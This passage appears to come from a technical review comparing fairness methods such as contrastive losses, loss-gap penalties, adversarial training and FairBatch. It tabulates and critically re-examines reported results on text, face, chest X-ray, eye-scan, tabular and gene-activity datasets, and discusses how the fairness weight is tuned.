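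| Contrastive, two-stage | 76.0 / 14.4 | 84.0 / 14.0 | 56.6 / 7.4 |

On tweet sentiment, the gap falls by about two thirds and accuracy rises. The rise depends on how the dataset was built. Dialect predicts sentiment in the training tweets but not the test tweets, so any method that stops the model from relying on dialect will improve test accuracy. The hate speech data has the same distribution in training and testing, and there the contrastive loss lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points and reduced the gap no more than null-space projection did.

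One-stage training did not change the gap on biographies. Two-stage training more than halved it but lowered accuracy by 26 points, too large a loss for screening biographies in hiring. Shen and colleagues suspected that the number of labels was the cause, so they retrained on nurses and surgeons only. The contrastive loss then cut the gap from 16.7 to 4.9, while accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. Adversarial training cut the gap to 10.4 with almost no loss of accuracy.

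### The loss-gap penalty

Shen and colleagues tested the penalty on differences between cell losses, which they proposed in 2022, in nearly the same way, again with frozen encoders and ten runs. They tested one version that compares each cell's loss with the average for its label and another that compares it with the average over all examples. The second version also pushes the model to do equally well on every label.

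This time the baselines included simpler remedies. Downsampling discards examples from the larger group within each label. Reweighting gives rare cells more weight in the loss. FairBatch changes how often training samples each cell, based on the current gap. Another method trains under an explicit equal-opportunity constraint.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: macro-F1 | Biographies: gap |
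|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1 | 40.2 | 82.2 | 76.0 | 16.7 |
| Null-space projection | 72.8 | 36.8 | 79.5 | 71.4 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial training | 74.5 | 30.6 | 79.7 | 70.9 | 16.8 |
| Downsampling | 76.2 | 15.0 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 9.2 |
| Reweighting | 76.2 | 14.7 | 76.2 | 69.2 | 8.6 |
| Explicit constraint | 75.2 | 15.9 | did not converge | – | – |
| FairBatch | 75.8 | 15.4 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 10.8 |
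| Loss gap, within label | 75.0 | 10.8 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 12.8 |
| Loss gap, overall | 75.2 | 11.5 | 81.7 | 75.1 | 12.7 |

The accuracy columns report what the paper calls micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each example has exactly one label. Macro-F1 averages F1 over occupations, so each occupation counts equally, however many examples it has.

On tweets, the penalty has the smallest gap in the table. Its gap is also smaller than the 13.9 of the previous year's contrastive loss, though that loss was slightly more accurate. The cross-entropy scores in the two papers match to the second decimal, so the comparison is reasonably safe. Reweighting needs no new loss term, yet its gap was within a point of the contrastive loss's, and it was slightly more accurate. Most of the improvement on tweets seems to come from correcting the imbalanced training set, which either approach can do.

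On biographies, the penalty cut the gap by about 4 points and lowered accuracy by half a point, whereas the one-stage contrastive loss had not reduced the gap. FairBatch reduced the gap more at the same accuracy, and reweighting halved it but lowered accuracy by 6 points. Shen and colleagues attribute FairBatch's lead to the uneven sizes of the occupations, since resampling works better than reweighting when training uses small random batches. When they kept only the eight most common occupations and a small training set, FairBatch failed to learn a usable model but the penalty still worked.

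### Hiding the group and equalising errors

Many methods try to make predictions fair by hiding the group in the representation. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen and colleagues tested whether representational and empirical fairness go together. They call a model representationally fair if nobody can recover the group from its representation, and empirically fair if its error rates match across groups.

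To measure the first property, the researchers trained an attacker, a small neural network that predicts the group from the model's final representation. Its accuracy is the leakage. An attacker that only guesses would score 50% on the tweets and about 54% on the biographies, where men are the majority. The researchers used the same attacker design for every model, and a better attacker might recover more information about the group. For the second property, they used the root-mean-square gap.

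The experiments also included two contrastive losses. One subtracts a group term computed over the whole batch, as was done in 2021. The other computes the group term within each label, which matches equalised odds more closely. The gated model in the table takes the group as an extra input, so it does not hide group information. All results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Gap | Leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Gap | Leakage |
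|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.3 | 38.8 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Null-space projection | 73.3 | 14.4 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 11.4 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial training | 75.6 | 9.6 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 9.4 | 88.6 |
| Gated model | 76.2 | 9.9 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 9.6 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 9.4 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 10.5 | 98.0 |
| Loss gap, overall | 75.2 | 9.9 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 11.6 | 97.2 |
| Contrastive, whole batch | 75.8 | 11.9 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 15.7 | 76.3 |
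| Contrastive, within label | 74.1 | 15.9 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 14.8 | 84.9 |

The whole-batch contrastive loss makes the group hardest for an attacker to predict on both datasets, and on tweets the attacker does little better than guessing. But four other methods have smaller gaps on tweets, and on biographies neither contrastive loss reduces the gap by more than 0.1 points compared with cross-entropy. An attacker can recover the group perfectly from the gated model, yet that model has one of the smallest gaps on both datasets.

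Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the two kinds of fairness. They sorted the methods into five families, fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to each family's results, and drew 20,000 points from each distribution. The correlation was 0.07 on tweets and −0.22 on biographies. This is weaker evidence than a sample of 100,000 points would usually provide, because the points derive from 40 training runs and the correlation depends largely on where the five families happen to lie. The rows for the gated model and the contrastive losses are stronger evidence.

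This does not refute the argument behind FSCL and CS-InfoNCE, which concerns only the group information that remains within each label. Leakage measures all information about the group, including what can be inferred from the label. In the biographies, 91% of nurses are women and 85% of surgeons are men. Guessing the more common gender in each occupation is right for 63% of the training biographies, so a representation that recorded only the occupation would have a leakage of 63% and still satisfy equalised odds. It would be better to test an attacker within one occupation at a time, which Shen and colleagues did not do.

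Their result does undercut the looser claim that hiding more group information makes the errors more equal. The contrastive models leaked 76% and 85% on biographies, well above 63%, so their representations still held gender information that occupation does not explain. A classification head can use that information, or ignore it even when an attacker could easily find it. This is why methods that act on predictions or sampling can shrink the error gap while leakage barely changes. Anyone who justifies a contrastive loss by its representations therefore still has to measure the error rates.

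The table also revises the 2021 results. Adversarial training's gap on tweets fell from 30.6 in the earlier papers to 9.6 here, and its accuracy rose. Null-space projection's gap fell from 36.8 to 14.4. The loss-gap paper acknowledges that both baselines improve with a larger tuning budget. Much of the contrastive loss's original lead came from poorly tuned baselines.

The number of labels again affected how the methods ranked when Shen and colleagues built smaller versions of the biography task with two, four, six and eight occupations. On accuracy and gap together, the contrastive losses were among the best methods for two occupations, competitive for four and six, and worst for eight. Each version has its own test set, so only the ranking of methods is comparable across versions.

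### Chi and colleagues' comparison

Chi and colleagues trained all of BERT instead of freezing it, used a two-layer head, and ran every setting with five random seeds. They measured F1 and the gap that sums each group's distance from the overall rates. For biographies, they also summed the gap over the 28 occupations, so the biography gaps in their plots are on a different scale from the gaps in the tables above.

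Their baselines were cross-entropy, adversarial training with one discriminator, adversarial training with three, and null-space projection. They adapted the last three to equalised odds by removing group information separately for each label. They plotted the results instead of tabulating them, so the methods can be compared only in the regions of the plots that they describe.

Two-stage contrastive training and null-space projection gave the best trade-offs. On biographies they performed about equally well, but the contrastive results varied less between seeds. On Jigsaw, the contrastive method had a smaller gap and steadier results at an F1 of about 0.58, while null-space projection did better between 0.62 and 0.64. The contrastive method also reached the highest F1 of any method. A moderation team that wants to keep most of its F1 would often be in the range where null-space projection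 does better.

Null-space projection, however, is applied to an already trained encoder, and Chi and colleagues found that its results varied drastically with the choice of encoder. It worked well with the encoder from the cross-entropy epoch that did best on validation data, but barely reduced the gap with the encoder from the last epoch of the same training. With BERT without fine-tuning, F1 dropped sharply as the projection removed more directions. The method also did poorly with an encoder trained with SupCon.

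Both adversarial methods were unstable and consistently worse, especially on biographies. This finding needs some caution because Chi and colleagues searched over four temperatures, four batch sizes and four ways of altering the text for the contrastive losses, but list only four values of the weight for adversarial training with one discriminator. Better tuning cut the adversarial gap by two thirds in Shen and colleagues' tweet experiments, so it might have helped here too. The comparison also leaves out reweighting, resampling and every prediction penalty, all of which did well in the other papers.

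Chi and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the biography representations. After cross-entropy or SupCon training, biographies of people with the same occupation clustered together, but those of men and women tended to form small clumps within each cluster. Adding CS-InfoNCE mixed the clumps, as intended. The maps do not show how much of the gap this mixing removed.

### Newer language models

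As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeated either contrastive method, or the loss-gap penalty, on a large language model. The closest tests use a different model, method or measure.

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) reran the biography task on frozen representations from an embedding model built on Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It reprinted the 2022 BERT scores for the contrastive and loss-gap methods, so it didn't test them on the new model. The stronger encoder alone barely reduced the fairness gap. With cross-entropy, accuracy rose from 82.3% on BERT to 85.5%, but the gap only fell from 14.9 to 13.9.

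| Method on Mistral-based representations | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.5 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial training | 84.8 | 9.7 |
| Adversarial training, balanced data | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| Gated model | 85.3 | 16.5 |
| Gated model, balanced data | 84.4 | 7.3 |
| Leteno and colleagues' penalty | 85.2 | 10.0 |

The paper's own penalty discourages statistical dependence between the classifier's hidden layer and that of a second network trained to predict gender. It reduced the gap by 3.9 points and accuracy by 0.3 points. The gated model was fair on BERT with balanced data, but here, without balancing, it was less fair than cross-entropy, so its advantage came from the balancing.

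Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, tested a true equalised-odds penalty on predictions, using soft rates and the same gap formula as Chi and colleagues. They used a sentence-embedding encoder and four seeds, and tested on Jigsaw comments grouped by race and on five medical occupations from the biographies. When the loss was a plain weighted sum of cross-entropy and the penalty, the setting with the second-highest weight on fairness, out of six, gave 74.1% accuracy on Jigsaw and a gap of 5.1 points. The setting with the highest weight on fairness reduced the gap to 0.1 points, but accuracy fell to 50.8%, little better than random guessing.

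The method proposed by Du and colleagues averages gradients over recent batches, so that a cell missing from one batch still counts, and steers training towards a chosen ratio of the two losses. On Jigsaw, the setting that favoured fairness most gave 69.8% accuracy with a gap of 2.6. On biographies, the plain sum of the losses did better over part of the range. It reached 90.6% accuracy with a gap of 7.4, while the new method at equal preference reached 85.3% with a gap of 7.8. Du and colleagues list no model trained without the penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty reduced the gap overall.

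The largest language model with a training penalty is PaLM 2 S, which a Google team used in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024). The team classified toxicity on Civil Comments, the collection behind Jigsaw, both by prompting the model directly and by training a logistic regression on its last-layer representations. The prompted model flagged benign comments about Muslims as toxic 1.89 times as often as benign comments about Christians, and those about Jews 1.48 times as often. For the logistic regression, the ratios were 2.24 and 1.71.

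The team then penalised the distance between groups' score distributions on benign comments, which addresses only the false-positive half of equalised odds. This gave better trade-offs than correcting the scores afterwards, and both methods generally beat adding a fairness instruction to the prompt, which left the ratios for Muslims and Jews at about 1.4. The penalty requires training, so it cannot be used on a model that can only be prompted. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) addresses that case for equalised odds by adjusting the outputs of closed models.

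Work from 2026 still leaves the contrastive question open. *FairNVT* (2026) includes a group-aware contrastive method among its baselines on the biographies, but its BERT encoder is frozen. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the root-mean-square gap to study training on synthetic text with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The model chooses between two occupations instead of 28, and its training includes no fairness term.

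*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) covers 16 open models with up to 9 billion parameters, prompted to pick one of the 28 occupations without any fairness training. It measures the gap as the total variation distance between the occupations predicted for men and for women, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each occupation's share. This measure ignores the true label. Because men and women in the dataset hold different jobs, a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 23 points, based on the training counts that Shen and colleagues published. SmolLM2-1.7B has a gap of only 13.3 points, with an accuracy of 28.7%.

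## Experiments on faces, medical data and tables

In the text experiments, the contrastive losses ranked among the best methods when the task had two labels and among the worst when it had eight. Datasets of photographs, medical scans and tables of personal data usually have only two labels, so they should suit these losses better. Nearly all the results come from the teams that designed the methods.

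### Celebrity photographs

Park and colleagues tested FSCL mainly on CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. In their leading experiment, the classifier predicts whether annotators called a person attractive, and the groups are men and women. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, for 100 passes through the data, then froze it and trained a classifier head for ten more. They averaged all results over three runs. With two labels and two groups, their gap is the average of the differences between the groups in true positive and false positive rates.

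The table gives the gap and then the accuracy, both in percentage points, for predicting attractiveness with three choices of group. Gradient reversal is a form of adversarial training. Fair distillation trains a network to imitate the features of another network, averaged over the groups.

| Method | Sex | Age | Sex and age combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.8 / 79.6 | 16.8 / 79.8 | 31.3 / 79.5 |
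| Gradient reversal | 24.9 / 77.2 | 14.7 / 74.6 | 22.9 / 78.6 |
| Fair distillation | 7.4 / 78.0 | 14.9 / 80.0 | 19.4 / 76.1 |
| SupCon | 30.5 / 80.5 | 21.7 / 80.1 | 24.4 / 81.7 |
| FSCL | 11.5 / 79.1 | 13.0 / 79.1 | 19.9 / 79.4 |
| FSCL+ | 6.5 / 79.1 | 12.4 / 79.1 | 17.0 / 77.2 |

When the groups are men and women, FSCL+ removes almost four fifths of SupCon's gap and lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. Fair distillation has a slightly larger gap than FSCL+ and is about one point less accurate. When the groups are young and old, FSCL+ improves on cross-entropy by only 4.4 points.

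Park and colleagues ran nine such tasks, and FSCL+ had the smallest gap in every one. On average, FSCL+ had a gap of 6.2 points and an accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 19.9 points and 80.2% for cross-entropy and 20.1 points and 80.7% for SupCon. SupCon had a wider gap than cross-entropy in five tasks, each with a single label and a single sensitive attribute. Three of the other four tasks combine two labels or two attributes.

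FSCL+ did worst when sex and age together defined four groups. It cut SupCon's gap only from 24.4 to 17.0, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.2%. Plain FSCL had a gap of 19.9 and an accuracy of 79.4%, so group normalisation narrowed the gap by 2.9 points but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. One likely reason is that the smallest cell, older men labelled attractive, has only 1,719 training photographs. That is about 1% of the total, so about a quarter of random batches of 128 contain none. When one appears, FSCL+ gives its cell as much weight as the cell of young women labelled attractive, which has 60,944 photographs.

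Park and colleagues publish no error rates by group, so readers can't check directly for levelling down, but the reported totals allow a rough estimate. Women labelled attractive and men labelled unattractive make up 70% of the training photographs, and cross-entropy presumably does best on these two common cells. Replacing cross-entropy with FSCL+ narrows the gap by 21.3 points and lowers accuracy by 0.5. If the test photographs have the same mix, and accuracy changes equally in the two common cells and equally in the two rare ones, then it rose by about 14 points in the rare cells and fell by about 7 in the common ones. On this estimate, some of the narrowing came from levelling down.

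The choice of tasks also favours a clean result, because Park and colleagues dropped the labels most closely tied to sex. Heavy make-up, for example, was dropped because the test set contains only 22 men wearing it. The comparison with other methods also needs some caution. FSCL has no fairness weight, so it gives one result per task. The adversarial methods do have one, but Park and colleagues searched only a narrow range, from 0.01 to 0.1, and adversarial training depended heavily on tuning in the tweet experiments. These are the initial figures for the method, which other teams have since re-run.

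### Adversarial training, missing group labels and stronger imbalance

Park and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on the attractiveness task, adding adversarial training to SupCon with gradient reversal at two different stages.

| Where gradient reversal enters | SupCon: gap / accuracy | FSCL+: gap / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.5 / 80.5 | 6.5 / 79.1 |
| While training the encoder | 21.0 / 76.6 | 9.0 / 79.2 |
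| With the classifier, encoder no longer frozen | 20.0 / 77.2 | 20.5 / 77.8 |

Gradient reversal helped SupCon but lowered its accuracy by three to four points. It made FSCL+ worse, and in the last row it eliminated FSCL+'s advantage. Park and colleagues think that retraining the encoder with cross-entropy and gradient reversal almost replaced the representation that FSCL+ had learned. They did not test cross-entropy alone, so the experiment does not show how much damage ordinary fine-tuning would do. The result is still a reason for caution when training an encoder contrastively and then adjusting all its weights on the final task.

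Adding synthetic faces designed to break the link between sex and attractiveness reduced the gap by a larger proportion for FSCL+ than for cross-entropy. The FSCL+ gap fell from 6.5 to 4.2 and its accuracy rose to 79.6%, while the cross-entropy gap fell from 27.8 to 24.1.

Park and colleagues also compared FSCL+ with group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO), which concentrates training on whichever label-group cell has the highest loss. Stopping GDRO early gave a smaller gap of 4.0 but only 74.7% accuracy. Its most accurate version reached 77.1% with a gap of 8.0.

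FSCL+ requires a group label for each training example, and real datasets often lack these labels. Park and colleagues hid the sex label from part of the training data and tested two workarounds. One applies FSCL+ to the labelled photographs and SupCon to the rest. The other trains a classifier on the labelled photographs, uses it to predict the missing labels, and then applies FSCL+ to all the photographs.

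| Photographs with a group label | SupCon for the rest: gap / accuracy | Guessed labels: gap / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5 / 79.1 | – |
| Half | 13.4 / 79.3 | 12.8 / 79.4 |
| A quarter | 18.7 / 80.0 | 13.4 / 79.5 |
| A tenth | 20.7 / 80.2 | 16.5 / 79.6 |
| A twentieth | 23.4 / 80.6 | 18.8 / 78.5 |

Losing half the labels doubles the gap. With 5% of the labels, or about 8,000 photographs, guessing the missing ones gives a smaller gap and higher accuracy than SupCon with gradient reversal does with every label. The other approach does not beat it on the gap. A face usually shows a person's sex clearly, so guessing probably works better here than it would for race in a loan application.

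The version of FSCL that trains the encoder without task labels had a gap of 14.8 and an accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 29.4 and 75.7% for an ordinary contrastive loss without labels.

Park and colleagues varied the imbalance using UTK Face, a set of about 20,000 faces. The task is to predict gender, and the groups are Caucasian people and everyone else. In the 10,000 training photographs, one group has two, three or four times as many men as women, and the other has the reverse ratio. The 2,400 test photographs are balanced. FSCL+ had the smallest gap at every ratio, its lead grew as the imbalance increased, and its accuracy stayed close to SupCon's. Grouping by age gave a similar result. Park and colleagues present these results in plots, without a table. Even at the highest ratio, each rare combination of group and gender has 1,000 training photographs, so the experiment doesn't test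 how the method handles scarce data.

None of these ratios meets the condition of Park and colleagues' theorem, which for two labels requires a ratio above 4. Only their pet dataset does, with five times as many black cats as white cats and five times as many white dogs as black dogs. FSCL and FSCL+ reduced the colour bias on this dataset more than any other method they tried. Accuracy also rose, as it did on the tweets, because the test data is balanced.

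### Chest X-rays

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning*, used a loss closely related to FSCL, with the same negatives but only positives from other groups. They tested it on two X-ray collections, detecting COVID-19 in 77,887 images and any abnormality in 112,120 images. They started from a DenseNet-121, an image network, pretrained on a third X-ray collection. They trained it with the contrastive loss for ten passes over the data, then fine-tuned the whole network with cross-entropy for one more.

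Lin and colleagues base their main measure on the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rather than on equalised odds. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative. They calculate it for each group using that group's positives and the negatives from all groups, and the measure is the highest group result minus the lowest. Each group's result is its true positive rate averaged over many possible thresholds, so differences in false positive rates do not affect the measure.

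The supplementary tables list both rates by group. The table below compares cross-entropy with the fair contrastive loss, in percentage points. The two middle columns show how the AUC changed for the groups on which cross-entropy performed best and worst.

| Task and groups | AUC gap | Best-served group | Worst-served group | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, sex | 1.2 → 0.4 | −1.3 (men) | −0.2 (women) | 1.0 → 0.7 | 1.0 → 4.5 |
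| COVID-19, race | 21.0 → 18.2 | −3.8 (Black) | −1.0 (other) | 29.0 → 22.7 | 35.9 → 29.3 |
| COVID-19, age | 10.0 → 6.8 | −1.9 (under 75) | +1.3 (75 and over) | 18.7 → 13.2 | 11.4 → 10.4 |
| Abnormality, sex | 0.9 → 0.5 | −0.8 (women) | +0.4 (men) | 1.1 → 2.8 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| Abnormality, age | 5.1 → 4.3 | −1.0 (under 60) | 0.0 (60 and over) | 9.9 → 12.5 | 0.5 → 2.2 |

The AUC gap narrowed in all five settings, but both parts of equalised odds improved in only two of them. For abnormalities by age, both parts got worse. Most of the narrowing was levelling down, since the best-served group lost AUC in every setting and the worst-served group gained in only two.

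Contrastive training narrowed the false positive gap between racial groups by 6.6 points, but only by raising false positive rates in every group, and by more in the groups where they had been lower. Cross-entropy wrongly flagged 54% of the COVID-free images from Black patients, 22% of those from white patients and 19% of those from other patients. After contrastive training the figures were 58%, 29% and 29%. The true positive rate rose from 68% to 72% for white patients and from 58% to 61% for other patients, but fell from 87% to 84% for Black patients.

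Ordinary SupCon narrowed the AUC gap in two of the five settings, both comparisons by age. For COVID-19 by age, it had the same AUC gap as the fair loss (6.7 points) and a slightly higher overall AUC (0.808 against 0.801), so choosing pairs by group did not help in that case. The cross-entropy stage may explain some of the weak results, since it updates the whole encoder after training with the fair loss. Lin and colleagues did not test a frozen encoder.

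The published confidence intervals make the results look more certain than they are. For cross-entropy on the COVID-19 task, the interval for the overall AUC runs from 0.8162 to 0.8171. A test set of 15,709 images should give an interval of roughly ±0.007. The published interval is about 14 times narrower, as expected if it measures the uncertainty of the average over the 200 resampled test sets that Lin and colleagues drew. The AUC difference between men and women, 1.2 points, has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so its apparent reduction could easily be due to chance. Resampling the test set also ignores the variation between training runs.

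The preprint's abstract wrongly attributes the cross-entropy baseline's gaps to the new method. The journal version, *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest Radiograph Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that the method handles only one sensitive attribute at a time and that the team did not assess calibration.

### A prediction penalty on eye scans and X-rays

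Kurian and colleagues tested their worst-group penalty with cross-entropy and no contrastive loss, and they treated age, race and sex together. They trained models to detect glaucoma from a dataset of 3,300 maps of the retina and to predict three conditions at once from a dataset of 82,282 chest X-rays. They trained each model with six random seeds and chose each model's decision threshold to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data.

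Their gap uses ratios instead of differences:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min_g \mathrm{TPR}_g}{\max_g \mathrm{TPR}_g} + \frac{\min_g \mathrm{FPR}_g}{\max_g \mathrm{FPR}_g}\right)$$

The toxicity classifier, with true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60 and false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.20, would have a gap of 0.375. The gap can shrink even when the classifier gets worse for both groups. If the classifier wrongly flagged another 20% of the benign comments about each group, the false positive rates would rise to 0.30 and 0.40, but the gap would fall to 0.25.

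The table shows this gap averaged over the three attributes, and the change in AUC relative to cross-entropy. "Just train twice" trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first one got wrong. The mutual-information method trains the representation to carry less information about the group.

| Method | Eye scans: gap | AUC change | X-rays: gap | AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
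| Cross-entropy | 0.354 | (AUC 0.845) | 0.254 | (AUC 0.749) |
| FairBatch | 0.330 | −0.028 | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| GDRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Just train twice | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Mutual information | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
| Worst-group penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The penalty cut the gap by about a third on eye scans and by half on X-rays, and AUC barely changed. On eye scans, the improvement over cross-entropy is several standard errors for each attribute. The penalty's lead over the other fairness methods is less certain, because the averages of 0.226 and 0.252 on eye scans have standard errors of 0.033 and 0.044. Adversarial training had a smaller gap than the penalty by sex on the X-rays (0.044 against 0.054), and the mutual-information method had a smaller gap by age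 on the eye scans (0.258 against 0.269).

Both halves of the penalty contributed. On eye scans, using only the half that targets missed disease gave a gap of 0.255, and using only the half that targets false alarms gave 0.248.

Kurian and colleagues do not publish the rates for each group, so it is unclear which groups gained or lost. Levelling down seems less likely than with a penalty on the difference between groups, because the worst-group penalty never pushes correct scores the wrong way. The nearly unchanged AUC also suggests this. But unlike AUC, the gap depends on a threshold, so some of the improvement could come from a threshold that flags more people in every group.

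### Income, credit and health records

Tayebi and colleagues tested FairContrast, their method of pairing some examples across groups, on three datasets:

- Adult has 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the groups are men and women.
- German Credit has 1,000 people. The task is to predict whether they will repay a loan, and the groups are people above and below the age of 25.
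- Heritage Health has about 50,000 patients. The task concerns an index of their risk of dying within ten years, and there are nine age groups.

Tayebi and colleagues ran each method five times and measured the demographic-parity difference, not equalised odds. The table lists accuracy, followed by the largest difference over the five runs.

| Method | Adult | German Credit | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
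| Cross-entropy network | 84.5% / 0.186 | 78.5% / 0.313 | 84.6% / 0.647 |
| Contrastive, with the sensitive attribute flipped to make positives | 84.5% / 0.164 | 78.0% / 0.066 | – |
| FairContrast | 84.4% / 0.026 | 78.0% / 0.010 | 84.3% / 0.414 |

FairContrast reduced the difference sharply on the first two datasets, and accuracy fell by at most half a point on any of the three. The second row suggests that the choice of pairs matters, since that method uses the same kind of loss but reduces the difference much less on Adult. The comparison leaves out ordinary SupCon, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the pairing rule. The German Credit result depends on very few people. If the test set is a fifth of the data, it has 200 people, and only a minority are under 25.

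FairContrast's result on the Adult dataset rules out equalised odds. About 30% of men and 11% of women in the dataset earn more than $50,000. If men and women had the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f, the shares predicted to be high earners would differ by 0.19 × (t − f). A difference of at most 0.026 would then require t − f to be no more than about 0.13. Because about 24% of people in the dataset are high earners, such a classifier could be right at most 79% of the time. FairContrast was right 84.4% of the time, so its error rates must differ between men and women. Because demographic parity and equalised odds conflict here, the result provides little evidence about whether the method would help with equalised odds.

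Tayebi and colleagues do not report rates for each group, so it is unclear whether the difference on Adult shrank because the model predicted high incomes for more women or for fewer men.

### Gene activity in men and women

Ko and colleagues tested FairHICON, which keeps men and women apart in the representation, on four small gene-activity datasets. Three concern three-year survival with brain, liver or lung cancer, and the fourth concerns asthma. They repeated each experiment ten times and held out 20% of the patients for testing. The table compares FairHICON with the strongest of their three baselines on overall AUC, a standard contrastive method with a small neural network as its classifier. The last column shows what they call the equalised odds difference, for which the paper's main text gives no formula.

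| Disease | Men / women in the data | AUC for men | AUC for women | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain cancer | 141 / 105 | 0.933 → 0.940 | 0.746 → 0.807 | 0.206 → 0.188 |
| Liver cancer | 129 / 68 | 0.692 → 0.762 | 0.581 → 0.636 | 0.161 → 0.175 |
| Lung cancer | 128 / 144 | 0.658 → 0.644 | 0.593 → 0.628 | 0.077 → 0.116 |
| Asthma | 206 / 330 | 0.697 → 0.735 | 0.699 → 0.734 | 0.075 → 0.066 |

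The baseline had a lower AUC for women than for men in all three cancers, and FairHICON raised women's AUC each time. Men's AUC fell slightly, and only for lung cancer, so there was little levelling down.

The equalised odds difference shows no such pattern. Ko and colleagues write that FairHICON minimised the bias measures while achieving the best accuracy on every dataset, but its equalised odds difference is lowest on only two of the four, brain cancer and asthma. On liver cancer, another baseline did better, at 0.156. The two measures can give different results because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients within each sex, while error rates depend on where one shared threshold falls. If a model ranks women better but gives them lower scores overall, its AUC for women rises but it misses more of the women at risk.

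The tests are too small to settle the question. The liver cancer test sets have about 14 women each, split almost evenly between the two outcomes, so a single changed prediction moves the women's error rate for that outcome by about 14 points. On brain cancer, FairHICON leads the baseline by 0.018, but the standard deviation between runs is 0.059 for FairHICON and 0.095 for the baseline.

Ko and colleagues also compared FairHICON with separate models for each sex. On liver cancer, they report that FairHICON reached an AUC of 0.722 for women, against 0.521 for a model trained only on women. But their main table gives 0.722 as FairHICON's AUC for both sexes together and 0.636 as its AUC for women. The advantage for women is therefore probably about 0.12, not 0.20.

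Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict a patient's sex from the output of the encoder shared by both sexes. Its AUC was between 0.53 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. Ko and colleagues call this near random, although the 0.61 for liver cancer and asthma suggests that some information about sex remains. A more flexible classifier might find more of it, as with the attackers that Shen and colleagues trained on text.

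## How the penalty weight is chosen

Prediction penalties and the contrastive loss of Chi and colleagues both need a fairness weight λ, which theory does not determine. Developers choose it by training the model with different values of λ and comparing the results. Copying a value from another paper rarely works, because the same λ can have a strong effect in one setup and a negligible effect in another.

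### Why λ has no natural scale

The effect of λ depends on the sizes of the fairness term and the task loss. Cross-entropy summed over a batch of 32 is 32 times the average, so switching from the average to the sum makes any given λ 32 times weaker. The task loss also depends on the number of labels. A model that gives every label the same probability has a cross-entropy of 0.69 with two labels and 3.33 with 28. Whether a larger λ strengthens the penalty is also a convention. Khatti and colleagues multiply their fairness term by 1/λ, so a smaller λ means a stronger penalty.

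The scale of the penalty also depends on the gap formula. The toxicity classifier has a gap of 0.30 by Chi and colleagues' formula and 0.15 by Park and colleagues', so a penalty built on the latter needs twice the λ for the same effect. Khatti and colleagues square the gap. The derivative of a squared gap is twice the gap, so with the same weight, their penalty's gradient is a fifth as large as that of an absolute gap when the gap is 0.1, and a twenty-fifth as large when it is 0.02.

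In one-stage training, the temperature τ also matters, because it affects the contrastive terms but not cross-entropy. If an encoder gives every pair of vectors the same similarity, the contrastive gradient is proportional to 1/τ, so it is 20 times larger at the lowest temperature Chi and colleagues tried (0.1) than at the highest (2.0).

Batch size affects CS-InfoNCE especially strongly because of how Chi and colleagues normalise it. Each anchor has only one positive, but they divide its loss by the number of other vectors in its cell. This gives every cell about the same total weight, whatever its size. It also weakens the push against each vector in the cell with the square of the cell's size, while SupCon's pull towards each positive weakens only in proportion to the batch.

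In the batch of eight comments, CS-InfoNCE overcame SupCon's pull between toxic comments about group B once λ exceeded 1.9. If a batch instead had the proportions of the Jigsaw comments, and toxicity were unrelated to mentions of Black identity, the threshold in the smallest cell would be about 1.5 for 32 comments and about 15 for 256. Chi and colleagues tried both batch sizes, but no λ above 5 on Jigsaw. Their strongest setting would reverse the pull in the smaller batch but only weaken it in the larger one.

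### How Chi and colleagues tuned λ

For each dataset, Chi and colleagues searched over four temperatures, four batch sizes and four ways of altering the text. In one-stage training, they also searched over four values of SupCon's weight γ. They kept the settings with the best classification performance and then varied only λ.

| | Two-stage | One-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in the accuracy search, per dataset | 64 | 256 |
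| λ on Jigsaw | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 | 0, 1, 2, 5 |
| λ on Bias-in-Bios | 0, 1, 5, 10 | 0, 1, 5, 10 |

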